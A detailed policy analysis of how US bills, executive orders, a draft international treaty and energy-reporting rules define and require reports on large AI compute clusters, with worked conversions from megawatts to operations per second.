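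The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), avoids this problem. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of what Beam took, and require approval for those above 10²². To enforce these limits, inspectors would monitor every "covered chip cluster", defined as one with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025 and have a capacity of about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ OP/s, some 6,300 times less than the capacity in the federal tests.

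The draft counts chips, but it also defines which chips belong to the same cluster. Chips belong together if they are in the same place, if the links between separate machines add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Google's links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s would not meet the speed condition, but the groups of chips would still count as one cluster because they were working on one task.

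Scher and colleagues also partly address the old problem of number formats by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers in bits. The H100 scores about 15,840 (in trillions) at either 16-bit or 8-bit precision, because halving the length doubles its speed. Rubin scores 64,000 at 16-bit and 140,000 at 8-bit, so owners of newer chips would still need to know which format to use.

With a threshold this low, it hardly matters whether Ohio and Georgia are counted together. Each has nearly 3,800 times the capacity that triggers the draft's duties, so both would be on the register anyway. The drawback is that the draft would cover a great many small owners. One of its examples is three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building, which a university department could easily have.

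The draft would also require much more than a report. Within 120 days, each country would have to move all its covered clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips, including their locations, serial numbers and connections. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Such detail makes sense for a treaty between governments that don't trust each other, but it would be excessive for a domestic law meant to show where the largest clusters are.

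### Splitting and aggregation rules

Any threshold gives the owner of a cluster just above it a reason to split it, since each part might then avoid the reporting duty. Laws usually address this with aggregation rules, which add the parts together before comparing the total with the threshold. BIS's 2024 proposal had no such rule, though its network test would combine sites with fast enough links.

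Scher and colleagues include a rule that countries must not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips to evade this requirement". But motive is hard to prove when there are honest reasons to build in two places. The owner of the sites in Ohio and Georgia could say that each local utility had only about 50 megawatts to offer, and this might well be true.

Adding up all computing capacity under common control avoids arguments about motive. A company would count its own sites and those of its subsidiaries, and if the total exceeded 10²⁰ OP/s, it would report each site above a lower threshold, such as 10¹⁹. The Ohio and Georgia sites would both appear in the report, whether or not they were linked, while the firm with 20 small sites would have nothing to list. The lower threshold would also spare large companies from listing every server room.

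A test based on common control doesn't cover a cluster whose sites belong to two unrelated firms. A rule could require each owner to name any outside site it knows its machines have worked with, but an owner that only rents out chips may not know. The developer knows where it trained the model, so asking the developer is probably the simplest solution.

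## Bills in Congress since December 2024

On 19 December 2024, a month before President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Mitt Romney of Utah and four other senators introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill would have imposed a duty on cluster owners by law, which is harder to undo than an executive order.

Most of S. 5616 was about models, and the duty on cluster owners took up only a few lines. The bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department that could prohibit the release of a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, if the developer had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber risks.

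### Is the network speed a condition?

The bill calls a large cluster a "covered data center" and defines it as "a set of physically co-located machines" with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ OP/s, "including those connected by data center networking" of over 100 Gbit/s for training the models it covers. These figures match those in the 2023 order. The senators did not adopt BIS's changes to the location and network tests.

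Under the order, a cluster had to meet the network condition as well as the other two. S. 5616 puts the word *including* before the network condition, and that word normally introduces an example. On that reading, the bill covers data centers whether their machines have fast or slow links.

The bill would therefore count a building with two smaller halls and only slow links between them as one covered data center. Such a building could escape the order, but under the bill its owner couldn't avoid the duty by slowing down the network. The bill would also cover chips in one building that train together over slow links by Google's method, which BIS's test could miss. It would still not cover two half-sized sites, one in Ohio and one in Georgia.

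Two arguments support treating the network speed as a condition. First, courts try to give every part of a statute some effect, and the network clause would have none if it were only an example, because the words before it already cover the machines it mentions. Second, the clause is the only part of the definition that refers to training, so if it is not a condition, even a hall of bitcoin-mining machines might qualify. On balance, the network speed still looks like an example, because the senators could have copied the order's clear list of conditions and did not. But they may just have shortened the list carelessly.

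### An address and a name

The owner of a covered data center would have had to report only the center's location and the owner's name. The order had also required total computing power. Without that figure, the government could not have distinguished a cluster just above the threshold from one as large as Colossus 2. The omission is odd, because owners have to work out their capacity anyway to know whether they must report.

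Of the firms in the Ohio example, only Harrow, which owns the machines, would have had to report the cluster. The verb *own* covers existing clusters, which BIS's draft arguably did not. But it doesn't cover planned clusters, so the government would not have received the six months' notice that BIS wanted. The bill also applied to any "person", American or foreign, so a foreign company that directly owned a cluster in Texas would have had to report it. BIS's draft seemed not to require this.

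S. 5616 would have required the Commerce Department to recommend changes to the definition of a covered model at least every two years. It had no such requirement for data centers, so the 10²⁰ threshold would have stayed the same until Congress amended it. As chips improved, more owners would have had to report, though this might not have mattered much because each report would have been short.

A separate know-your-customer duty would have required cloud providers and sellers of advanced chips to record each foreign customer's name, internet address, ultimate owners and where the customer would use the product. They would also have had to report foreign customers or transactions that could threaten national security. BIS's January 2024 draft covered only cloud providers, so no provider would have checked on a foreign buyer who took the chips home.

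Breaking any of these rules, even by failing to send in an address, carried a fine of up to $1 million a day. A large cluster can earn more than that. If Harrow's 60,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, they bring in about $2.9 million a day.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. The bill lapsed two weeks later, when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

### The AI safety bills of 2026

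Congress returned to AI safety in the summer of 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, and in July Obernolte introduced the shorter *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) and, with Representative Ted Lieu, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). In the Senate, Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, or Secure AI Act.

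The safety duties in these five texts fall on companies that develop or offer models. A cluster's computing speed does not trigger any of these duties.

| Text | Trigger | Who has the duties | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $50 million in revenue | Model developers | Discussion draft, June |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Capability thresholds that Commerce would set | Model developers | In House committee, June |
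| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties based on revenue and AI spending | Model developers | Introduced in July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of computing and at least $500 million in revenue from the technology | Companies that operate a model and offer it to others | Introduced in July |
| Secure AI Act | High performance at tasks that pose a serious risk | Model providers | In Senate committee, July |

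The committee stages come from the bill tracker PolicySoup's pages on *H.R. 9477 (119th)* (the incident bill) and *S. 5061 (119th)* (Warner's bill). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then will lapse, as S. 5616 did. In *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (July 2026), the law firm King & Spalding wrote that Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended.

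Members of Congress have proposed basing duties on models before. A 2025 bill to have the Energy Department test advanced AI also used training compute to determine which models it covered, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as any company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is *large* if, over the previous three years, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a *very large* developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending.

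A company with a very large cluster could stay out of the higher tiers. Suppose Quill has no products yet and rents all 60,000 chips in Ohio for a year at $2 an hour each. It pays about $1.05 billion, enough to meet the spending test if it uses the chips for development. But because it has no revenue, it isn't a large frontier developer and doesn't have to publish a safety framework or register with the government. Under the June draft, Quill would not have been a frontier developer at all.

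The FRONTIER Act lets a new Commerce official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, raise these thresholds but not lower them. When raising them, the official must consider advances in algorithms and hardware. But better algorithms are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold, as Egan and Heim noted. Because the official can't lower the thresholds, a developer could eventually build an equally dangerous model with less compute and have no duties under the Act.

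The Kill Switch Act sets its computing threshold in dollars, at $100 million, based on the market price of cloud computing in the United States. At an assumed $3 an hour for an H100, that buys 33 million chip-hours, or about 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. This is roughly half the FRONTIER Act's threshold. A cluster of 101,000 H100s, the size that just met the 2023 order's test at 16-bit, would use $100 million of computing in two weeks. If prices fall, $100 million will buy more operations, so the threshold in operations will rise without an amendment, though the bill also requires the Department of Homeland Security to update its definitions every year.

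This bill could cover some compute providers. If Marlow, the cloud provider in the Ohio example, ran Quill's model on its own servers and sold access to it, Marlow would be operating the model and offering it to others. Once it earned $500 million a year from doing so, it would have to be able to shut the model down and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. If Marlow only rented out the machines, it would have no duties under the bill, because those duties come from operating the model and offering it to others.

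After ordering a shutdown, the department would have to check that the company had complied, including by on-site inspection. To do that, it would need to know where the model was running, but the bill doesn't require companies to report this in advance.

Warner's Secure AI Act has no compute threshold. Instead, a board of officials and outside experts would develop tests to decide which models are capable enough to be covered. Providers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model, including its parameters, at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 a day. They would also have to enter it in a government registry of publicly available models, which would exclude any that a company kept for its own use.

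Under all five texts, Harrow could double its cluster in Ohio without having to file a report, since it neither develops nor offers models. The June draft would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, assess trends in computing infrastructure each year, but the section on the Center gives it no power to demand figures from owners. Another section provides for a report on the security of model parameters, data centers and open-source software.

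Some other bills place duties on data centers themselves. H.R. 8488 would require disclosures before anyone builds an "AI-focused" data center, and a House committee received it in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *HR 8488*. Warner's S. 5054 would require reports from data centers with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts. S. 5616 appears to be the only federal bill since December 2024 with a trigger measured in operations per second.

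### The voluntary framework of June 2026

The Trump administration has also focused on models. In early June 2026 the White House issued Executive Order 14409, which King & Spalding describes as a voluntary framework for testing before release. Developers may give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before the planned release so it can test them for cybersecurity risks.

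Warner's bill would require this kind of access, but developers could release a model without the government's approval. In a letter that Sen. Warner's office (2026) published on 4 August, senators asked the administration to work with Congress on "a clear public framework" for AI. The framework is about models awaiting release, so a company like Harrow presumably has nothing to submit under it.

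### Counting chips in China and at home

None of the five safety bills would require American owners to report their clusters. In June 2026 James Moylan, who represents Guam in the House, proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill under which the Secretary of Commerce would report in detail on China's clusters and on Chinese chip designers such as Huawei (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment would place no new duty on American chip designers.

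The Secretary would report to Congress within 180 days and then every year for three years. The report would cover:

- the speed of Chinese AI chips, their number, and where manufacturers make them;
- the clusters behind the leading Chinese models, including their location and the number and type of chips;
- the location, power and computing capacity of data centers for advanced AI;
- Chinese companies' use of computing power in other countries through the cloud.

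The 2023 order also required American owners to report location and capacity. The amendment specifies operations per second "at relevant precision levels", while the American cluster tests in the order, BIS's draft and S. 5616 did not mention number formats.

Moylan's amendment would have the Secretary compare Chinese figures with American ones where applicable, but it includes no new way to collect the American figures. In January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 47 to 0 to approve a separate bill calling for such a report, according to Mollenkamp's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*.

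The *SCALE Act* (2026), a discussion draft by John Moolenaar, depends even more on American figures. It would have Commerce presume against any export of AI hardware that would give China, Russia and other "countries of concern" more than 5% of the amount in the United States, including hardware they use remotely. If the United States had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, the limit would be 1 million, but if Commerce missed a quarter of the American chips, the limit would fall to 750,000.

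The draft does not require American owners to report, so Commerce would have to estimate the national total. It could probably do this fairly well from chip makers' sales, without knowing where each cluster was. The need for a national total is therefore a weaker reason to require cluster reports than it first appears.

### Why the bills target developers

The FRONTIER Act gives the clearest explanation for targeting developers. It directs the Under Secretary to set thresholds that "encompass the artificial intelligence models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk" and exclude the rest. It defines that risk by what a model might do, such as help someone make a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or escape its developer's control. A company that only owns the computers cannot test a model for these dangers or fix them.

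Reps. Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The press release from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes the bill as imposing a duty on developers of the most powerful systems.

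State law probably also helps explain the focus on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from Trahan's office explains that the Act would stop states from placing certain kinds of new duties on AI developers, and that this clause is aimed at laws in California, New York and Illinois. It adds that the sponsors matched the ban to the subjects the Act covers. A federal bill meant to replace state rules for developers will naturally consist mostly of such rules.

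Some sponsors were also concerned about small companies. The Kill Switch Act requires the department to consider the burden on them, and S. 5616 included a warning against keeping new entrants out of the market. This concern may explain the revenue thresholds, but it is a poor reason to leave out the owners of very large clusters, because those owners are not small companies.

These reasons for regulating developers do not rule out also requiring a short report from cluster owners. The sponsors have not explained why they left out such a requirement, so any explanation is an inference. A wish to avoid President Biden's order is an unlikely reason, since the FRONTIER Act uses the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models. Strong industry opposition is also unlikely, since the trade associations that commented on BIS's 2024 draft said little about its cluster test.

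A more likely explanation is that Congress now treats data centers as an issue of electricity, water and land. Warner announced his two bills together on 21 July, one on models and national security and the other on data centers' use of resources. The second bill would send reports to the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency, which have no role in his plan for testing models.

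The FRONTIER Act would probably leave states free to require cluster reports. It would bar states from imposing duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, so a state could still ask Harrow for the address and capacity of its machines. Google or Meta, which both develop models and own clusters, might argue that such a law is a transparency rule for developers and is therefore banned. Congress may also change or drop the ban. Representative Chip Roy called the June draft's proposal to override state laws a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

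## Reports triggered by electricity use, 2024 to 2026

Reporting requirements triggered by electricity use are further along than those triggered by computing speed. BIS never finished its rule on quarterly cluster reports, but European data center operators have been filing reports since 2024. In December 2026 President Trump signed a law requiring American utilities to report how much electricity they sell to data centers.

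These rules all use watts, but some count only the power that servers, storage and network equipment can draw, known as IT power, while others count the whole site, including cooling. A site with 20 megawatts (MW) of IT equipment might need 25 MW altogether.

### Europe's database and Britain's security bill

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 covers data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power. Operators had to file their first reports by 15 September 2024, and must now file by 15 May each year. They report the site's name, owner, operator, location and floor area, along with its electricity use, water use and reused heat. They also report server capacity, but the unit is based on a benchmark for ordinary servers, so it is a poor measure of AI chip capacity.

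About 770 data centers reported in the first round, just over a third of the number the European Commission thought the rules covered. The Commission keeps the figures for individual sites confidential and publishes only totals. Outsiders therefore can't use the database to look up a particular cluster or check which operators failed to report.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill also uses power as a trigger, though the government is more concerned with security than with energy. As introduced in November 2025, the bill covers data centers with at least 1 MW of IT power, or 10 MW if a company runs the site only for its own needs. Operators would have to register with a regulator, manage risks to the site, report serious incidents within 24 hours, and give a fuller account within 72 hours. The maximum fine would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

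The higher threshold for a company's own data centers conflicts with the advice of Heim and colleagues, who wanted developers that supply their own compute to face the same rules as other providers. But the difference matters little for large AI clusters because they use far more than 10 MW.

### The American survey

The United States still relies mostly on estimates. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026), Smith, Hubbard and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that data centers could use 11.8% of the country's electricity by 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. They start from planned equipment shipments and model how much electricity each device will use.

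Companies publish little that could replace such a model. *Information Is Power*, Maksimov's paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a 2024 review of 13 major operators of AI data centers. Only Google disclosed how much electricity its AI hardware used, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers' electricity use separately from that of other operations.

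On 25 March 2026 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026) launched three voluntary pilot studies of data centers. It identified 196 companies operating data centers in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area, and planned to ask each about at least one site. It used online surveys in the two states and in-person interviews around the capital. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, servers and cooling.

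On the same day, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley asked EIA to make annual reporting mandatory, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). EIA (2026) replied on 9 April that it planned to develop a mandatory survey after a second round of pilots in at least three more states. It expected to finish both rounds by 30 September. The pilots would also collect data on floor area, year of construction, power generated on site, and power usage effectiveness (a site's total power divided by its IT power).

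The mandatory survey had not begun by early December 2026. On 27 November, EIA proposed an annual survey, Form EIA-872, for every data center with at least 1 MW of IT design capacity. EIA is taking comments until 26 January 2027 and plans to run the survey later that year. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) points out that the notice doesn't list the questions or specify whether companies would have to answer. A voluntary survey would fall short of what EIA told the senators in April, and Europe's experience suggests that many companies might ignore it.

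EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, each taking about nine hours, whereas BIS's 2024 draft would have taken each company hundreds of hours.

EIA would publish only aggregate figures, under a 2018 law on the confidentiality of official statistics that also bars agencies from using survey answers for anything but statistics without the respondent's consent. EIA could therefore know the size of Harrow's site in Ohio but be unable to tell BIS. The promise of confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to answer honestly, but it also makes the survey nearly useless as a register of AI clusters.

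### Reports from utilities

The company that sells the electricity can also report it. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026 (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026), requires utilities to report their sales to data centers separately, according to Edwards (*What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026). The Act is mainly an overhaul of federal permits for energy and infrastructure (Patel, *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump*, 2026).

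EIA will have to add these sales to Form 861, its annual form for utilities, according to the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). Utilities already have the meter readings and little reason to hide a customer, so the figures should be fairly reliable. But if a utility reports only one total for all its data centers, nobody could tell how much each one bought. Electricity that a site generates for itself would not appear.

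Grid operators need to know about individual sites. In July 2026, PJM, whose grid serves customers in 13 states, proposed a registry of large electricity users whose power it could cut during shortages (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). Federal regulators have since approved a requirement that utilities report customers of 50 MW or more to such a registry, according to 商傳媒.

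The registry exists because grid operators need to know where data centers are, regardless of what they compute. Maksimov describes a voltage fluctuation in Virginia that made 60 data centers switch to their own generators at once, which forced power plants to cut their output quickly to prevent wider outages.

### Four bills compared

Several members of Congress want data centers to report directly. Senator Mark Warner's bill is the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S. 5054). In June, Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced H.R. 9183, on AI's environmental effects (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). Representative Eugene Vindman introduced the Data Center Oversight Act in late October (Edwards, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*, 2026).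 Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would go much further, stopping the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes laws to protect the public. It would also require regular reports on the data centers.

| Sponsor | Trigger | Who reports, and to whom | Public? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner | 25 MW or more | Operator, to the state or to the Energy Department and EPA | Yes | Up to $50,000 a day, or $100,000 if the violation is knowing |
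| Beyer and Barragán | Over 50 MW, with AI equipment | Operator, to EPA | Yes, except confidential business information | No set amount |
| Vindman | Existing and proposed data centers | Operator, to EIA | Yes | Up to $1 million a day |
| Sanders | AI work at scale, or over 20 MW with dense racks or liquid cooling | Secretary of Energy, to Congress | Yes | No fine, but subpoenas and inspections |

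Warner's bill has the most detailed list. Each year an operator would report a site's monthly electricity use, peak demand, self-generated power, water use and backup power. The operator of a new site would have to send estimates 180 days before opening, about the same notice BIS wanted for clusters. Confidentiality agreements could not block these disclosures, and officials could check for false reports by asking utilities for the same information.

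The list would require operators to state how much fuel they store on site for backup power. The government would put the reports online, which seems unwise for this item because a saboteur could read it.

The Beyer and Barragán bill replaces a 2024 proposal that would have made reporting voluntary. An operator that missed the deadline would first get a request to correct the problem. If it still hadn't reported six months after the due date, EPA could impose a penalty based on the size of the site and the length of the delay. Vindman's bill would also require operators to disclose who owns a site, whether the owners signed secrecy agreements with public officials, and whether the site is within 1,000 feet of a home, school or hospital.

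The fines in Warner's bill are small for a large cluster. A $100,000 fine would equal about 3% of a day's earnings from Harrow's chips, and Vindman's maximum fine would equal about a third.

The Sanders definition is unusual because it has two alternative tests. A site that develops or runs AI models "at scale" counts whatever its power use, though the bill doesn't define scale. Any other site counts if it exceeds 20 MW and is designed either to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or to cool its hardware with liquid. Equipment on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" counts together if the same company, or companies under common control, own or operate it. If a fibre link is enough to connect two sites, a site in Ohio and another in Georgia could count as one data center. However, "otherwise connected" comes after "contiguous" and "adjacent", so a court might limit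 it to nearby sites with some physical connection.

Other members have used power thresholds for related purposes:

- S. 4213, in the U.S. Congress, would have operators report energy and water use to their state for each site with a peak demand of at least 25 MW.
- The No Harm Data Centers Act, also in the U.S. Congress, would make data centers pay more of their costs. It adds up the demand of a group of facilities and applies above 50 MW.
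- Representative Chip Roy's POWER Act would have the Energy Department report on the energy and water use of sites that qualify for faster federal permits, which must need more than 100 MW, according to Texas Scorecard's *Rep. Roy Files Legislation To Track Data Center Water and Energy Use*.
- The Ratepayer Protection Act, which passed the House by 417 votes to 3 in September, concerns who pays for the grid and applies above 100 MW. Senate Democrats blocked it, as Broadband Breakfast reports.

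Like the AI safety bills, these bills will lapse with the current Congress unless they become law first. Some may well be reintroduced, since Democrats will control the House from January and Barragán sits on one of the committees that received her bill.

### Who operates the building?

The Ohio site is far above all these power thresholds, but it's unclear who would report it. Warner defines an operator as "any person that operates a covered data center", which is circular. If Tilden, the landlord, runs the power and cooling while Marlow runs the machines, both could fit the definition. Tilden seems the more natural choice because it would have the electricity and water bills. Tilden could then file a complete report without mentioning Harrow, Marlow or Quill.

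This arrangement is common. Many organisations rent space, equipment or services in a data center that another company owns and operates (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Beyer and Barragán bill also puts the duty on operators, so it could have the same problem. Vindman would require operators to disclose ownership, but this would reveal Harrow only if "ownership" covers the machines as well as the building.

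The Sanders bill would have the Secretary of Energy gather the information, by subpoena if necessary, rather than require any of the four firms to file a report. The Secretary would have to list "all financial vehicles involved in the operation" of each site, which could include Harrow or a company that lent it money to buy chips. Broader verbs would also help cover more firms. Senator Hawley's *GRID Act* (2026), a bill on data centers' power sources, covers any private company that "owns, operates, or maintains" a data center of 20 MW or more, or plans to do so within five years.

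### From megawatts to OP/s

Comparing these thresholds with the 10²⁰ OP/s in the 2023 order first requires an estimate of the share of a site's power that reaches its IT equipment. Maksimov gives a range of 60% to 95%, and the calculation here assumes 80%.

The next step needs the total power per chip, including its share of the ordinary processors, memory and network. By Epoch AI's estimates, the Norwegian building that CoreWeave uses has 42 MW for its 20,096 B200 chips, or 2.09 kilowatts per chip. Each B200 performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ OP/s at 16-bit precision without sparsity. For a 25 MW site, that gives:

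- 25 MW × 0.8 = 20 MW for IT equipment;
- 20,000 kilowatts ÷ 2.09 ≈ 9,570 chips;
- 9,570 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁹ OP/s.

The same method works for the other thresholds. The first two rows need no adjustment for cooling because those rules count only IT power.

| Threshold | B200 chips | OP/s at 16-bit | Share of 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 MW of IT power (EU) | 240 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.6% |
| 1 MW of IT power (EIA's proposal) | 480 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2% |
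| 20 MW (Sanders) | 7,700 | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 19% |
| 25 MW (Warner) | 9,600 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 24% |
| 50 MW (Beyer and Barragán) | 19,100 | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 48% |

A site full of B200s would need about 105 MW to reach 10²⁰ OP/s at 16-bit precision. The power threshold in Warner's bill is about a quarter of that, and the one in Beyer and Barragán's bill is just under half. Both bills would therefore cover every B200 cluster that met the order's test at that precision, and many smaller ones.

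Both bills would also cover some clusters that the order did not cover. In the earlier example of 48,000 B200s split evenly between Ohio and Georgia, neither site reached 10²⁰ OP/s. But each site would need about 50 MW for its computing equipment alone, or 63 MW with cooling, so both bills would require a report on each site.

These results are rough. The figure for a 25 MW site falls to 1.8 × 10¹⁹ if the IT share is 60% instead of 80%, and rises to 2.8 × 10¹⁹ if it is 95%. At 8-bit precision, every figure in the table doubles, which puts a 50 MW site only 4% below 10²⁰.

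The conversion from power to computing speed also changes with each generation of chips. Microsoft's H100s in San Antonio use about 1.47 kilowatts each. At that rate, a 50 MW site would hold about 27,000 H100s and reach 2.7 × 10¹⁹ OP/s. B200s provide nearly 1.8 times the computing speed for the same power.

As chips become more efficient, a fixed power threshold lets larger clusters go unreported. If we assume a Rubin chip needs 3 kilowatts in total, 5,700 of them running at 8-bit precision reach 10²⁰ OP/s on about 17 MW of IT power, or 21 MW for the whole site. This cluster could meet the order's test and still be too small for Warner's bill. Reaching the same speed at 16-bit precision would take about 94 MW, so the problem is not yet serious if clusters are measured at that precision.

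A bigger problem is that many data centers hold few or no AI chips. A 50 MW site whose ordinary servers store photographs and process bank payments could have an electricity report much like that of an AI cluster. If ordinary servers use half of the IT power at a 50 MW site, its AI chips provide only 2.4 × 10¹⁹ OP/s, the same as a 25 MW site with only AI chips.

Lawmakers have tried to separate AI data centers from other sites. Warner's bill defines an AI data center as one that has at least one graphics processor and uses at least 20% of its structure for AI, but this definition applies only to the bill's tax provisions, and the reporting duty covers other data centers too. The Sanders test of 20 kilowatts per rack is more useful, since a rack of 72 B200s would draw about 150 kilowatts. It would still include some sites that do no AI work, such as a large bitcoin mine with liquid-cooled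 machines.

### What a government concerned with AI safety would learn

Warner's reports would give officials a public list of large sites, naming each site's operator, and some warning before new sites open. The list would be a good starting point for finding clusters, because officials could set aside the smaller sites and ask the operators of the rest what machines those sites contain.

Electricity figures also roughly indicate how busy a site is. If a site with a peak demand of 50 MW uses 34,000 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month, its average demand is about 47 MW, so its machines are probably working almost all the time. A half-empty building, or one full of idle chips, would use much less. Officials could not tell from the total whether the machines were training a model or answering users' questions.

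More detailed electrical data might help with that. According to Maksimov, power use during training can jump or drop in less than a second, as the machines alternate between computing and saving their progress. When the machines answer users, demand is lower and steadier, and follows users' daily habits. A monthly total doesn't show these patterns. To help energy analysts and grid planners, Maksimov wants operators to report the electricity used for training separately from the electricity used to answer users. Those figures would be at least as valuable to officials who oversee AI, but a landlord like Tilden could not supply them without asking its tenants.

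The reports would also lag behind growth. Under Warner's bill, an operator has until 31 December to report on the previous calendar year, so if an existing site doubled in size in January 2027, its annual report might not show this until December 2028. A site can grow much more than that before the report is due. CoreWeave's site in Denton, for example, grew more than sixteenfold in nine months.

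None of the three bills with a power threshold would require reporting of the number or type of AI chips, the speed of the network between them, or the names of the customers and their models. The chip details would be the easiest to add, because the owner knows what it bought. With the chip type and number, an official could calculate theoretical maximum capacity instead of guessing it from megawatts. EIA could add the question to Form EIA-872, since it already asked about servers in its pilots, but the confidentiality rules would keep each site's answer from the officials who most need it. Congress would do better to put the question in a bill like Warner's, and could keep the answers out of the public version if it considered them sensitive.

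## What a cluster report shows that a model report does not

Suppose Congress required two short reports. The owner of every cluster above 10²⁰ OP/s would report the cluster's location and capacity, as in the 2023 order, and update them when the cluster grew. The developer of every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would describe the training run, who holds the parameters, and the results of safety tests. Officials could then learn the following.

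| Question | From model reports | From cluster reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who could train a large model but has declared none? | No | Partly, since the owner may not be the user |
| Where are the machines? | Not usually | Yes |
| How fast is computing capacity growing? | No | Yes |
| How much capacity serves customers, and how much does the developer use itself? | No | No |
| What can a model do? | Yes, as far as the tests go | No |
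| How did the developer test it? | Yes | No |

Cluster reports are most useful for finding companies that could train a large model but haven't declared one. There may be many of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers and to other kinds of AI, such as systems that choose which advertisements people see. The analysis leaves out any models that Microsoft and Amazon develop for themselves because of limited information about the scale of that work.

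A register of owners would often not show which developers use the clusters, though. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI, a competitor, and a register of owners would have had the same entry for the cluster before and after the deal. Adding the name of the main user would fix this in most cases. The user can still be unclear when a cloud provider sells access to a developer's model on the provider's own machines. The developer earns part of the revenue but, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, may have no power to move those machines to research.

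Cluster reports would also show growth that model reports miss. OpenAI, the only leading developer that has disclosed the electrical power of its computers over several years, reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its electrical power, about 17-fold in those two years, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Regular cluster reports would let officials follow such growth at every large owner.

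Neither report would show how much of a developer's research its own AI models do, which may be one of the most important things to know about the developer. The testing group METR studied this at Anthropic using staff interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data, which a cluster's address and a figure in OP/s can't replace. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the gain due to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

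### A 90-day cross-check

Officials could learn more by comparing the two reports. Take a cluster with a capacity of 3 × 10²⁰ OP/s, which is about the size of Colossus 1 at 16-bit precision. In 90 days at 35% utilisation, it performs

3 × 10²⁰ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 8.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

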